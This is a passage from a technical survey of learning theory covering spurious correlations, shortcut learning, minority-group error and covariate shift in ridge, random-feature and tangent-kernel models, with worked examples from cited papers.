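Ordinary training failed in two of the games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough for training to succeed. The first theorem cannot predict this tenfold difference, because it takes ε as given and doesn't determine how close to the optimum a particular learner will get or which nearly optimal policy it will reach.

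## Exact results on spurious correlations in fixed-feature models

The share formula covers two rules that agree on every training example. Real training data usually contain some evidence against relying on a spurious feature. For example, a blue background accompanies most boats but not all of them. Bombari and Mondelli calculate how much a linear model still relies on such a feature, and then show that a very wide random-feature model relies on it about as much.

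### Ridge regression on a core and a spurious feature

Each input in their model has a core part c and a spurious part s, with d numbers in each. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The label is

g = c·θ_c + noise,

so the correct weight vector θ* has θ_c on the core part and zeros on the spurious part. They fit the weights θ by ridge regression on n examples, with a ridge of ρ = δ/n per example.

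Recall that C is the covariance between g and the output for an input with an unrelated core part c̃. If the fitted model has weights w_c and w_s on the two parts, that output is c̃·w_c + s·w_s. Only the second term can covary with g, so

C = w_sᵀ Σ_sc θ_c,

where Σ_sc holds the covariances between the spurious and the core numbers.

With no ridge, and at least as many examples as the 2d weights, the solution is ordinary least squares:

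θ = θ* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε.

Here Z is the matrix of training inputs and ε is the label noise. Since θ* puts no weight on s and the noise has mean zero, C averages to exactly zero over the noise, however strongly the two parts correlate. This is because each least-squares coefficient measures the contribution of one input coordinate with the others held fixed, and the background does not help predict the label once the core coordinates are included. In a single training set, the noise still produces a small C, at most of order log d/√d if n grows faster than d.

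A ridge changes this. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when n and d are both large and in proportion, C is close to

C = θ*ᵀ Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Q Σθ*,

where Q keeps the spurious numbers and sets the core numbers to zero. The effective regularisation τ is the positive solution of

1 − ρ/τ = (1/n) tr[Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹].

The matrix Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ multiplies the component of θ* along each eigenvector of Σ by λ/(λ + τ), where λ is the eigenvalue. Canatar and colleagues' learned fraction has the same form, with κ/P in place of τ. The true weights θ* lie entirely on the core part, but if the core and spurious parts correlate, the eigenvectors of Σ mix them. Shrinking θ* more along some eigenvectors than others then puts weight on the spurious part.

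### One core variable and one spurious variable

Take a single core variable and a single spurious variable, each with variance 1, and let α be the correlation between them. The label is the core variable plus noise. The formula reduces to

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

The table gives the fitted weights and C for α = 0.9.

| τ | Weight on core variable | Weight on spurious variable | C |
|---|---|---|---|
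| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The eigenvectors here are the sum and the difference of the two variables, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The core variable is half the sum plus half the difference. A small ridge penalty barely affects the coefficient on the sum but shrinks the coefficient on the difference a lot, so the spurious variable no longer cancels out.

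C peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), where its value is (1 − √(1 − α²))/2. Beyond the peak, C falls because the whole output shrinks. The ratio of spurious to core weight keeps rising, from 0.31 at τ = 0.1 to 0.82 at τ = 2, so a low C under a heavy ridge does not mean the model has shifted towards the core variable. As α approaches 1, the peak moves towards τ = 0 and its height approaches one half. Two perfectly correlated variables of equal size therefore share the fit equally even under a tiny ridge, as the share formula also predicts.

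This calculation takes τ as given, whereas the theorem derives it from the ridge, the data and the sample size. The theorem also holds only in high dimension. But the same expression for C applies to d independent pairs of such variables, provided the squared true weights sum to one. With 400 pairs and 2,000 examples, a ridge of about 0.07 gives τ = 0.1, and a ridge of about 0.35 gives the peak.

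### The best ridge for ordinary test error

Bombari and Mondelli also give a formula for the squared error on ordinary test data, in which backgrounds accompany labels as they did in training:

[σ² + τ²‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ^½θ*‖²] / [1 − tr(Σ²(Σ + τI)⁻²)/n].

The numerator is the noise variance σ² plus the error from shrinking the weights, which is proportional to τ² when τ is small. The denominator accounts for fitting the noise and increases linearly with τ. A small ridge penalty therefore always lowers the test error if there are more examples than weights. It also raises C, which is proportional to τ when τ is small.

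With the 400 pairs, α = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25, the test error is 0.417 without a ridge and falls to a minimum of 0.343 near τ = 0.14. At that point C is 0.23 and still rising towards its peak of 0.28. The core weight has dropped to 0.67, but on ordinary data the spurious variable makes up for most of the drop. The output therefore rises by about 0.91 for each unit of the core variable on ordinary data, but by only 0.67 on recombined data. Tuning the ridge on held-out ordinary data will therefore select a model that relies on the background.

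The general theorem is that the ridge with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where C is positive and increasing. It assumes that the core numbers are uncorrelated with variance 1 and that n is large enough relative to d. The required n is very conservative. It would be over 800,000 examples for the 400 pairs, but the formulas give the same ordering with 2,000.

C depends on more than correlation. One of the paper's upper bounds increases with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance, and decreases as the spurious part varies more when the core part is held fixed. The largest eigenvalue gives a concrete meaning to a "simple" background. Pixels of open water change together, so their covariance has a few very large eigenvalues.

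To check this on photographs, Bombari and Mondelli used 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core part and the border as the spurious part, then added varying amounts of random noise to the border. More noise flattened the border's spectrum and lowered C. It also raised ordinary test error but lowered the error on images with shuffled centres and borders. Treating the centre as the object is crude, since a boat often extends past it.

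Their other image test used a version of Color-MNIST in which the handwritten zeros are mostly blue and the ones mostly red. As in the theory, C for linear regression was close to zero with almost no ridge. C kept rising until the ridge reached about 10, while the ordinary test error was already falling at a ridge of around 0.1.

### A ridge that nobody set

When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer ReLU network on the same images, C stayed well above zero even without a penalty on the weights. Least squares does not predict this. They explain it using random-feature models, in which the nonlinearity acts as a ridge penalty.

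Suppose the number of random features p grows somewhat faster than n, n stays in proportion to d, and the nonlinearity is an odd function such as tanh. Then the model's output at a new input approaches that of linear ridge regression with a ridge per example of

(2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p))ρ.

When the nonlinearity is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the standard family for Gaussian inputs, μ₁ is the size of its linear part and μ̃² is the sum of the squared sizes of all its higher-order parts. The second term is a rescaled version of the ridge that the user sets. The first term remains even if that ridge is zero.

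The reason lies in the kernel matrix. The similarity between two examples z and z′ is a sum of powers of z·z′/2d. For two different examples this number is small, roughly 1/√d, so its higher powers are negligible. For an example and itself the number is about 1, and every power counts. Divided by p, the kernel matrix is therefore close to

μ₁²ZZᵀ/2d + μ̃²I.

The multiple of the identity appears in the solution where δ appears in the formula for kernel ridge regression. The model fits every training label exactly because its nonlinear part can adjust the output at each training point, but at new inputs it behaves like a penalised linear model.

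With d = 400 and n = 2,000, tanh gives an implicit ridge of about 0.05, which would make C about 0.17 for the 400 pairs. A nonlinearity ten times closer to linear on this scale gives a ridge of about 0.005 and a C of about 0.03. In Bombari and Mondelli's simulations, C was also clearly positive for an unpenalised tanh model and near zero for the almost linear one.

The formula also predicts that more examples reduce the implicit ridge in proportion to 1/n, so the model relies less on the spurious part. More parameters make no difference to an unpenalised model once it is wide enough for the theorem to apply, since p appears only in the second term. The theorem shows that the two kinds of model make matching predictions at individual inputs, including inputs from a different distribution, whereas earlier equivalence results matched only their training and test errors. This pointwise match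 is necessary for a statement about C.

The two-layer network's results had the same general shape as the tanh model's. But that network could change its features during training, so the match doesn't show that an implicit ridge caused the network's reliance on the background.

A more serious limitation of the theorem is that when n is proportional to d, the nonlinear part of the random features hardly affects predictions at new inputs, and the model learns only the linear part of its target. This agrees with the eigenvalues of order 1/dᵏ for degree-k monomials in the previous section, since a fixed-feature model needs roughly dᵏ examples to learn a pattern with such an eigenvalue. The theorem can therefore describe competition between two linear features, but not between a background that is linear in the pixels and an object that isn't, which is probably the more common case in photographs.

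### Memorising a background that predicts nothing

A model can associate a background with a label even when the two are unrelated. If one training photograph of a cat has an unusual pattern behind it, an over-parameterised model may later output "cat" when given the pattern alone. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analyse this case for random-feature and NTK models that fit all their training labels. The measure is again the covariance between a label and the model's output on an input whose core part has been replaced. Here the background comes from one training example and is unrelated to labels in general, so any covariance must come from memorisation.

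The derivation starts by training the model twice, with and without example z₁. The change in output at z₁ itself is the label g₁ minus what the model would have predicted without having seen it. For any other input z, they prove that

change at z = F(z, z₁) × change at z₁.

The factor F, the feature alignment, compares the features of z and z₁ after removing whatever the other training examples already account for. If z shares only its background with z₁, and the dimension is high, F is close to a constant γ that doesn't depend on the example. The covariance is then at most

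γ × √(test error) × √(variance of the labels).

If a model would predict g₁ without training on z₁, adding z₁ to the training set changes the model little, so it has little to memorise. The bound decreases as the test error decreases.

For a two-layer NTK model, γ has an exact formula that depends on the nonlinearity and on the fraction q of the input that the background occupies. If the derivative of the nonlinearity is a constant plus a Hermite polynomial of degree k, then γ = qᵏ⁺¹. For a background covering half the input, γ is 0.25 when k = 1 and about 0.004 when k = 7. A high-degree nonlinearity makes the features very sensitive to small differences, so two inputs that share only half their entries have almost unrelated features.

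The experiments put a frame of random noise around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, then tested the trained model on the frame alone, with the rest of the image set to zero. With more training images, test accuracy rose and the model recovered fewer labels from the frames. The NTK model with the degree-7 polynomial recovered fewer than the one with the degree-1 polynomial. Test accuracy also rose and frame-only accuracy fell in fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks, all of which can learn features.

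A model can fit every training label without learning a spurious rule. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) considers the extreme case of a kernel so narrow that no two training inputs count as similar. It shows that such a model memorises every training point but learns no correlations, and performs poorly even where a correlation would have helped.

### Larger models and minority groups

C describes average behaviour. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) instead measured error on the group that a model handles worst. They divided the data into four groups by label and spurious attribute, each of which is +1 or −1. The two majority groups, in which the attribute matches the label, made up 90% of the 3,000 training examples.

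Each input in the synthetic data has 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers. Each core number is the label plus noise of variance 100, and each spurious number is the attribute plus noise of variance 1. One can therefore predict the attribute almost perfectly from the spurious numbers, whereas the best possible rule for predicting the label from the core numbers is wrong about 16% of the time. The model is logistic regression on ReLU random features, without a ridge penalty. The training objective weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so all four groups count equally.

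A model too small to fit all the training data had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%. As the number of random features grew, the average error fell, but the worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, which is worse than guessing. The large models fitted every minority example in training but got most new ones wrong. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size.

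Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. They fed the images through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a random-feature classifier on its output. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features, while the lowest among models that fitted all the training data was 42.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blonde hair correlates with gender, they trained a whole ResNet. Its worst-group error rose from 25.6% at the smallest width to over 60% at larger widths.

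They attribute this to the increase in norm that memorisation requires. A large model can fit the data by relying on the spurious feature and memorising the few minority examples, or by relying on the core feature and memorising every example for which that feature is too noisy. To make the comparison exact, they analyse a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a great many pure-noise features. Each training example has nearly its own direction in the noise, so the model can correct its answer on one example with little effect on the others, and each correction adds a fixed amount to the squared norm of the weights. Relying on the spurious feature then requires a squared norm equal to a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of minority examples, while relying on the core feature requires one proportional to the size of the whole training set.

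If the minority is small enough, the smallest-norm solution relies on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove a worst-group error of at least two thirds for sufficiently large models, compared with less than a quarter for a model with no noise features. The proof requires the minority to be at most one example in 2,001, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts the results of the experiment with a 10% minority.

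Their analysis also explains why reweighting stops working. Once a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Multiplying an example's loss by ten doesn't change this classifier, but deleting examples can. When the researchers discarded majority examples until all the groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the data and gave a worst-group error of 15.1%.

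The harm in these experiments came from combining a model large enough to memorise with a small minority group and a spurious feature less noisy than the core one. Large models had the lowest worst-group error when the full-size synthetic data had groups of equal size, or when its spurious feature carried no information about the attribute. Exact results also show that more parameters can help random-feature models under covariate shift.

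### Gradient starvation

Three groups of researchers have used the tangent kernel to explain why neural networks rely on shortcuts, which are spurious features that are easy for a model to use. They differ on whether the cause is the loss function, the nonlinearity or the data.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, focus on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If m is the margin of an example (its label, +1 or −1, times the network's output), the size of the loss gradient for that example is

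1 / (1 + eᵐ).

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once a strong feature has given an example a large margin, the example contributes almost nothing to further training, and the model may never learn a weaker feature that appears in the same example. By contrast, when a fixed-feature model is trained with squared error, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks independently of the rest.

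To define starvation precisely, they take the matrix of a linearised network's gradients, with one row per training example, and multiply each row by that example's label. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives orthogonal directions, which they treat as the features, and the singular value s_j is the strength of feature j. Let z_j be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if increasing s_i² reduces z_j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the examples mix them slightly and the loss includes a small ridge penalty.

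Spectral decoupling, the proposed remedy, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs, which discourages very large margins. This exactly cancels the coupling between examples in the linearised equations. On a version of Color-MNIST in which the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%, and random label errors capped accuracy at 75%. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%.

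These gains partly reflect tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test environment to choose settings for every method they compared on the coloured digits, and the CelebA version of their method has four settings of its own. The decoupled network also still followed colour on images with colour but no digit, where its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinarily trained network's. But its predictions were much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

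### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, split a feature's "strength" into predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They vary availability by amplifying the feature or by hiding it behind layers of a random network. Because some reliance on a shortcut is optimal when features correlate, they compare a trained model's reliance with that of the statistically optimal classifier.

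In synthetic data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time, networks could prefer a less predictive shortcut if its amplification was high enough. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the core feature's amplification, excess reliance on it grew with the network's depth. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units introduced a bias. The image classifier ResNet-18 also favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive.

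For the theory, Hermann and colleagues assume that each class varies very little around its mean, and replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Let feature i have amplification a_i and class means ±μ_i. They rescale each feature slightly and ask how the prediction changes. For the linear kernel, the two features' sensitivities to rescaling are equal at every order of derivative. For the ReLU kernel they first differ at the ninth derivative, with the sign of

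a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

If the features are equally predictive, the ReLU kernel therefore favours the more available one. A ninth derivative establishes the direction of a bias but gives very little information about its size.

The result for the linear kernel is consistent with the two-feature example in the previous section, where a linear model gave 80% of the fit to a feature twice as large, because the two results measure different things. Under the small-variance assumption, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, so rescaling can change the size of the prediction but not its shape, and the sensitivity test detects nothing. That eigenfunction still weights feature i in proportion to a_i²μ_i. With amplifications of 2 and 1 and equal means, the weights are 4 to 1, which is the same 80:20 split as in the two-feature example.

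The linear models in the experiments probably avoided the bias for another reason. They had 3,200 examples, 100 input dimensions and overlapping classes, so the data determined the weights, and a fully converged linear fit compensates for any rescaling of its inputs. Similarly, Bombari and Mondelli show that C vanishes without a ridge. A linear model favours the larger feature when there is a ridge, or when several solutions fit the data and training selects one with a small norm.

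### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption of small variance. The network is linear, and the data form clusters, most of which share the spurious attribute. If cluster k holds a fraction π_k of the data and has mean μ_k, and v is the average variance within clusters, the kernel's eigenvalues are v plus the eigenvalues of Σ π_kμ_kμ_kᵀ. When the cluster means have similar lengths, the direction of a large cluster's mean has a large eigenvalue, and the network learns it first.

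Learning a feature first wouldn't matter if the others caught up. To see whether they do, Lim and colleagues derive the weights after training to the optimum on squared error. When the cluster means are at right angles to one another, the weight along mean k has size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

If one cluster has 90% of the data, another has 10%, and both have means of length 1, then v = 0.01 gives them similar weights, 0.99 and 0.91. With v = 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. The variance v plays the same role in this formula as τ in λ/(λ + τ), so the spread of the inputs acts like a ridge penalty. Assuming that v is close to zero removes this effect, which they argue is risky because the inputs in real image sets are widely scattered.

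Their formula also shows that maximising the margin can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. In the max-margin explanation, cross-entropy favours shortcuts because it keeps pushing for larger margins, but the squared-error solution favours the large clusters without any such push. Gradient starvation can't be the only cause either, because it depends on cross-entropy. Spectral decoupling doesn't remove the preference for large clusters. Lim and colleagues prove that as its penalty on the outputs grows without limit, the ratios between the weights approach those for squared error. Margin maximisation and gradient starvation may still make shortcut learning worse, and a moderate penalty may still help, as it did on the coloured digits.

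They acknowledge that a longer cluster mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. The spectrum is therefore an imperfect guide to a trained network's decision boundary. For orthogonal means, however, the contribution to the output at the cluster's centre is the weight times the length of the mean. This equals 1 − v/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so it increases with λ.

To test the idea on real networks, Lim and colleagues define availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the top eigenvectors of a network's tangent kernel. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. But the researchers had identified those shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so the high alignment partly reflects how they were chosen. A test on handwritten digits avoids this problem because they chose the shortcut in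 advance. It was a small patch in the corner of the image that appeared mostly with one class. As they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its alignment with the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network increased.

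## Exact results on error under distribution shift

A kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues also determine how much a shift in the test inputs will change the error, because the shift alters how much each unlearned pattern contributes to it. Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for this change in error that covers any kernel and any pair of training and test distributions.

### Re-weighting the unlearned patterns

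Write the target function as Σ aᵢψᵢ, where the ψᵢ are the eigenfunctions under the training distribution p, each scaled to have a mean square of 1 under p. Recall that, after P examples, the average fitted function contains a fraction Lᵢ = Pλᵢ/(Pλᵢ + κ) of pattern i. The part it misses is

vᵢ = aᵢ(1 − Lᵢ).

On the training distribution the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, so the average fit has a mean squared error of Σ vᵢ². Under a different test distribution p̃, the eigenfunctions can change in size and can become correlated. The overlap matrix records both changes:

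Oᵢⱼ = ∫ p̃(x) ψᵢ(x) ψⱼ(x) dx.

Its diagonal entries are the patterns' mean squares on the test inputs, and its off-diagonal entries measure how far two patterns rise and fall together there. If the distributions are the same, O is the identity matrix. The error of the average fit on the test inputs, called the bias, is

Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ.

Individual training sets give fits that scatter around the average, which adds a variance of

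(σ² + Σ vᵢ²) γ′ / (1 − γ), with γ = Σ Lᵢ²/P and γ′ = Σ Oᵢᵢ Lᵢ²/P.

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise. The unlearned patterns appear beside it because they disturb the fit in the same way as random label errors.

Suppose the target contains two patterns, each with a coefficient of 1, and the model has learned 90% of the first and 50% of the second from 20 noiseless examples. The unlearned parts of the coefficients are then 0.1 and 0.5.

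| Test distribution | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.260 | 0.015 | 0.275 |
| First pattern's mean square doubled, second's halved | 0.145 | 0.024 | 0.169 |
| First pattern's mean square halved, second's doubled | 0.505 | 0.012 | 0.517 |
| Mean squares unchanged, correlation of −0.8 | 0.180 | 0.015 | 0.195 |
| Mean squares unchanged, correlation of +0.8 | 0.340 | 0.015 | 0.355 |

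A shift can therefore lower the error by testing the model mostly on what it has learned, or by making its remaining errors cancel. In the second row, the total error falls even though its variance term rises, because that term gives more weight to well-learned patterns. If the label noise had a variance above about 2.9, the rise in the variance term would outweigh the fall in bias, and the same shift would increase the error.

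Canatar and colleagues combine these effects in a shifted overlap matrix,

O′ = O − I(1 − γ′)/(1 − γ).

Without label noise, the shift changes the error by exactly vᵀO′v. The shift therefore lowers the error for some targets if O′ has a negative eigenvalue, and raises it for others if O′ also has a positive one.

### Eights and nines

To test the formula, Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines, labelled −1 and +1. Every image was equally likely in training. They then adjusted the images' probabilities in testing, using gradient descent on the predicted error to get a favourable test distribution and gradient ascent to get an unfavourable one.

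Over 35 random trials, the predicted errors closely matched those of both kernel regression and trained networks for the favourable, unfavourable and unchanged distributions. The networks were fully connected, with a depth of three and 2,000 neurons in each hidden layer, and the regression used the corresponding tangent kernel. The match is good evidence for the formula in wide networks close to the lazy regime, the only regime in which the paper applies it to networks.

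Images with a high probability in the favourable distribution had a low probability in the unfavourable one. When the optimisation ran longer, the favourable distribution concentrated around a single image that the model already predicted well. A lower error after a shift is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a better rule. The fitted function depends only on the training data, and the shift changes only the inputs on which its error is measured.

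The same formula can be used to choose training data for a fixed test distribution. For a training set of 30 examples, the best training distribution favoured images near the centre of their class. It lowered the error at that size, but could do worse than uniform sampling for larger training sets. Each distribution optimised for a given number of examples put most of its probability on about that many images, so further examples added little.

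### Easier and harder shifts

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington obtain rigorous results by assuming much more about the data. The inputs are Gaussian, with one covariance matrix in training and another in testing. The label is the same linear function of the input in both, plus noise. The number of examples, the input dimension and the number of random features grow in proportion, so the model again learns only linear functions.

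Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along the i-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and rᵢ the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. For ordinary least squares with n examples and D inputs, the average error is

σ² · D/(n − D − 1) · (average of rᵢ/λᵢ).

The formula excludes noise in the test labels. It shows that a shift can increase test error when the training inputs hardly varied along some direction. The data then determine the weight for that direction poorly, and any error in the weight adds more to the test error if the test inputs vary more along that direction.

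In the 400 pairs of core and spurious variables from the previous section, the training variance was 1.9 along the sums and 0.1 along the differences. Recombining the core and spurious parts at random makes both variances 1. This raises the average of rᵢ/λᵢ from 1 to 5.3. With 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the error rises from 0.17 to 0.88. C averages to zero, but least squares still does badly on recombined data because its weights are imprecise.

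A ridge increases the reliance but greatly reduces this imprecision. The ridge that minimises ordinary test error also minimises error on recombined data. At that ridge, C is 0.23, but the error on recombined data is only 0.32. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for random-feature models in the limit of infinitely many features. If the target weights have no preferred direction, the same ridge minimises error under every shift that preserves the average variance of the inputs. The 400 pairs behave this way because their true weights are equally large along the sums and the differences. The result need not hold for a target that favours some directions.

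Their ordering of shifts generalises the least-squares formula. One shift is easier than another if the ratio of its test variance to the other's never falls as the training variance λ increases, and its average test variance is no larger. Easier shifts therefore put relatively more of the test variance in the directions where the training data varied most. Breaking the correlation in the 400 pairs is a hard shift, because rᵢ/λᵢ is 10 along the differences and 0.53 along the sums.

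They prove that a harder shift never gives a lower error, provided the average variance stays the same and the label noise is below a threshold set by the nonlinearity. For ReLU and inputs of variance 1, the threshold is about 0.36. Above the threshold, an easier shift can give a higher error, for the same reason as in the two-pattern example. Tuning the ridge restored the expected order in their calculations.

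Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked, because one is easier in some directions and harder in others. In one example with four eigenvalues, changing the number of random features or the nonlinearity changed which of two such shifts produced the larger error.

### Extra parameters under covariate shift

The theorem on extra parameters applies to a model with no ridge and more random features than training examples, tested on inputs with the same average variance as in training. Let N be the number of random features and n the number of examples. The formulas of Tripuraneni and colleagues then take the form

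error = E∞ + A · n/(N − n),

where E∞ and A depend on the shift but not on N. Since A is positive, adding features always reduces the second term, which is A at N = 2n and a tenth of that at N = 11n.

The bias in this formula is the same for every N above n. The second term is variance, much of it due to the random draw of the features. Extra parameters therefore make the predictions vary less without changing their average, so they do not move the model towards a different rule.

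The ordinary and shifted errors are both linear in n/(N − n), so plotting one against the other for models of different widths gives a straight line. For a hard shift, the slope is at least 1, and the gap between the two errors never grows as the model gets wider. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with earlier measurements of CIFAR-10 classifiers, in which a 1-point gain in accuracy on the original test set tended to accompany a 1.7-point gain on a newly collected one. Those classifiers differed in more than width, so the shared pattern may have a different cause.

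Outside the theorem's conditions, extra parameters can increase the error. The variance climbs steeply as N approaches n from below. When the ridge is tuned on ordinary data, the computed error under a hard shift can still rise and fall as the model widens. It never rose when the ridge was tuned on the shifted data. Another calculation used an unusual nonlinearity, z·exp(−z²), and test inputs with a quarter of the variance of the training inputs. With a fixed ridge, the error then increased with width even when the model had more features than examples.

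### Why larger models did worse on minority groups

Sagawa and colleagues found harm from larger models, which is compatible with the theorem because their result concerns a different shift, training objective and measure of error. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied a case between these two settings.

| Result | Training objective | Error measured | Minority group in training | Effect of more features |
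|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Plain squared error | Average over one test distribution | No groups; one labelling rule | Never increases the error, under the conditions above |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted logistic loss | Worst group | Present, but small | Increases the error |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Plain logistic loss | Worst group | Present, but small | Error is high at every size |
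| Sagawa and colleagues | Plain loss, majority cut to match | Worst group | Same size as the majority | Reduces the error |
| Maity and colleagues | Plain squared error | Average within the minority | Present, with its own labelling rule | Reduces the error or leaves it level, but still high |

Moving from Sagawa and colleagues' training mix to a minority group changes how the label depends on the inputs, so it isn't a covariate shift. In their synthetic data, the core numbers are noisy, so the spurious attribute helps to predict the label even when the core numbers are known. The best possible classifier for the unweighted training mix would use both. It would be wrong on about 7% of all examples, compared with 16% for a classifier that used only the core numbers, but it would be wrong on about 54% of minority examples. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore doesn't have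 the lowest worst-group error.

Reweighting the groups equally makes the attribute uninformative, so the best rule for the reweighted data uses only the core numbers. A small model can learn a rule close to this one, but reweighting stops working once a model can fit every training example. The wide models have a worst-group error of about 55%, close to the ideal unweighted classifier's 54%, although this may be a coincidence. Small models trained with the plain loss already did badly on the minority, so there was no benefit from reweighting for extra features to remove. Bombari and Mondelli likewise note that the harmful effect of extra features was found with a reweighted objective.

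If the training data contain no minority examples, a model cannot memorise them, and researchers cannot reweight them or match the group sizes. The core and spurious features may then fit the training data equally well, in which case the model learns the solution with the smallest norm.

In the model of Maity and colleagues, the two groups have identical input distributions but different linear labelling rules, so no model can infer the group from the input. With unlimited data, a linear fit learns an average of the two rules, weighted by group size. If the majority makes up 90% of the data and its rule is the exact opposite of the minority's, the fit is −0.8 times the minority's rule. Its squared error on the minority is then 1.8² = 3.24 times the error from always predicting zero. Extra features can reduce the fit's variance, but they cannot remove this error.

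Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size helped most when the two rules differed greatly. When the rules were similar, it could do slightly worse than using all the data.

Greater width can be harmful even with plain training. Maity and colleagues found that over-parameterisation made minority predictions worse in linear regression with little noise. In random-feature classification, it reduced minority error when the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was acute, but increased it when the angle was obtuse. A claim that larger models are more robust, or less robust, has to specify the loss, the kind of shift and the group on which error is measured.

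### Proofs, approximations and recent extensions

Canatar and colleagues' general formula relies on two steps that they do not prove. First, they use the replica method to find the average of the logarithm of a quantity Z, which means computing the average of Zᵐ for whole numbers m and extending the result to m = 0. Second, they treat a weighted sum of many features as a Gaussian variable. Their simulations support both steps.

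Tripuraneni and colleagues use random matrix theory to prove their error formula and their results on ordering and width, assuming Gaussian inputs and a linear target. Their results on ridges tuned at finite width are numerical. Maity and colleagues prove the limiting minority error for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, but they read its trend with width from plots of the formula.

*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for random-feature regression under covariate shift during training by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The earlier formulas describe only the final fit. In *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025) restrict the kernel model to a random subspace of functions and find that this can save a great deal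 of computation under covariate shift without reducing how well the model learns.

*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of random-feature models for financial forecasting, counts only two earlier papers on random-feature ridge regression out of distribution. It argues that posterior drift, a change in the rule from input to label, deserves at least as much attention as covariate shift. It cites evidence that posterior drift can be the more common of the two in tabular data, because important variables are missing or hidden factors influence both inputs and labels. The noisy core feature in Sagawa and colleagues' data creates a similar problem, since a spurious feature becomes useful when the inputs don't fully reveal what determines the label.

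### What the formulas take as given

Predicting the error on a shifted distribution requires knowing which inputs will occur and their correct outputs. In the MNIST test, Canatar and colleagues computed the target's coefficients from the labels of all 1,000 images, including those left out of a given training sample. They acknowledge that the test distribution may be unknown when one chooses the training data.

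The requirement is harder to meet where training provided no data. In the earlier example with two features that always agreed in training, the model outputs −0.6 on the conflicting input (−2, 1). If the intended feature defines the target, the correct output is +1 and the squared error is 2.56. If the proxy defines it, the correct output is −1 and the squared error is 0.16. The model, the training data and the test input are the same in both cases. The formulas give the error under a shift only after someone has specified the intended rule, which the formulas cannot determine.

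Canatar and colleagues show that if the training inputs never vary along a direction that matters to the target, the model cannot learn that part of the target. Test inputs that vary along that direction then produce an error that more training data of the same kind cannot remove. Leaving out a direction can still help when data are scarce. In one simulation, the target depended on 60 directions, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only along those 40 gave a lower error than training on inputs that varied along all 60, although it left a small error that more such examples could not remove.

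Once a model has learned the right weights for a linear target, it makes no extra error on inputs outside the training range. Nonlinear targets can be much harder to extrapolate. Canatar and colleagues fitted a periodic function of one variable with a kernel that contained a limited set of frequencies. About as many examples as features were enough when the training inputs covered the whole test range, but the model needed more than a hundred times as many when they covered only a narrow interval. Narrowing the interval had reduced several of the kernel's eigenvalues almost to zero.

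## Theorems about networks that learn their features

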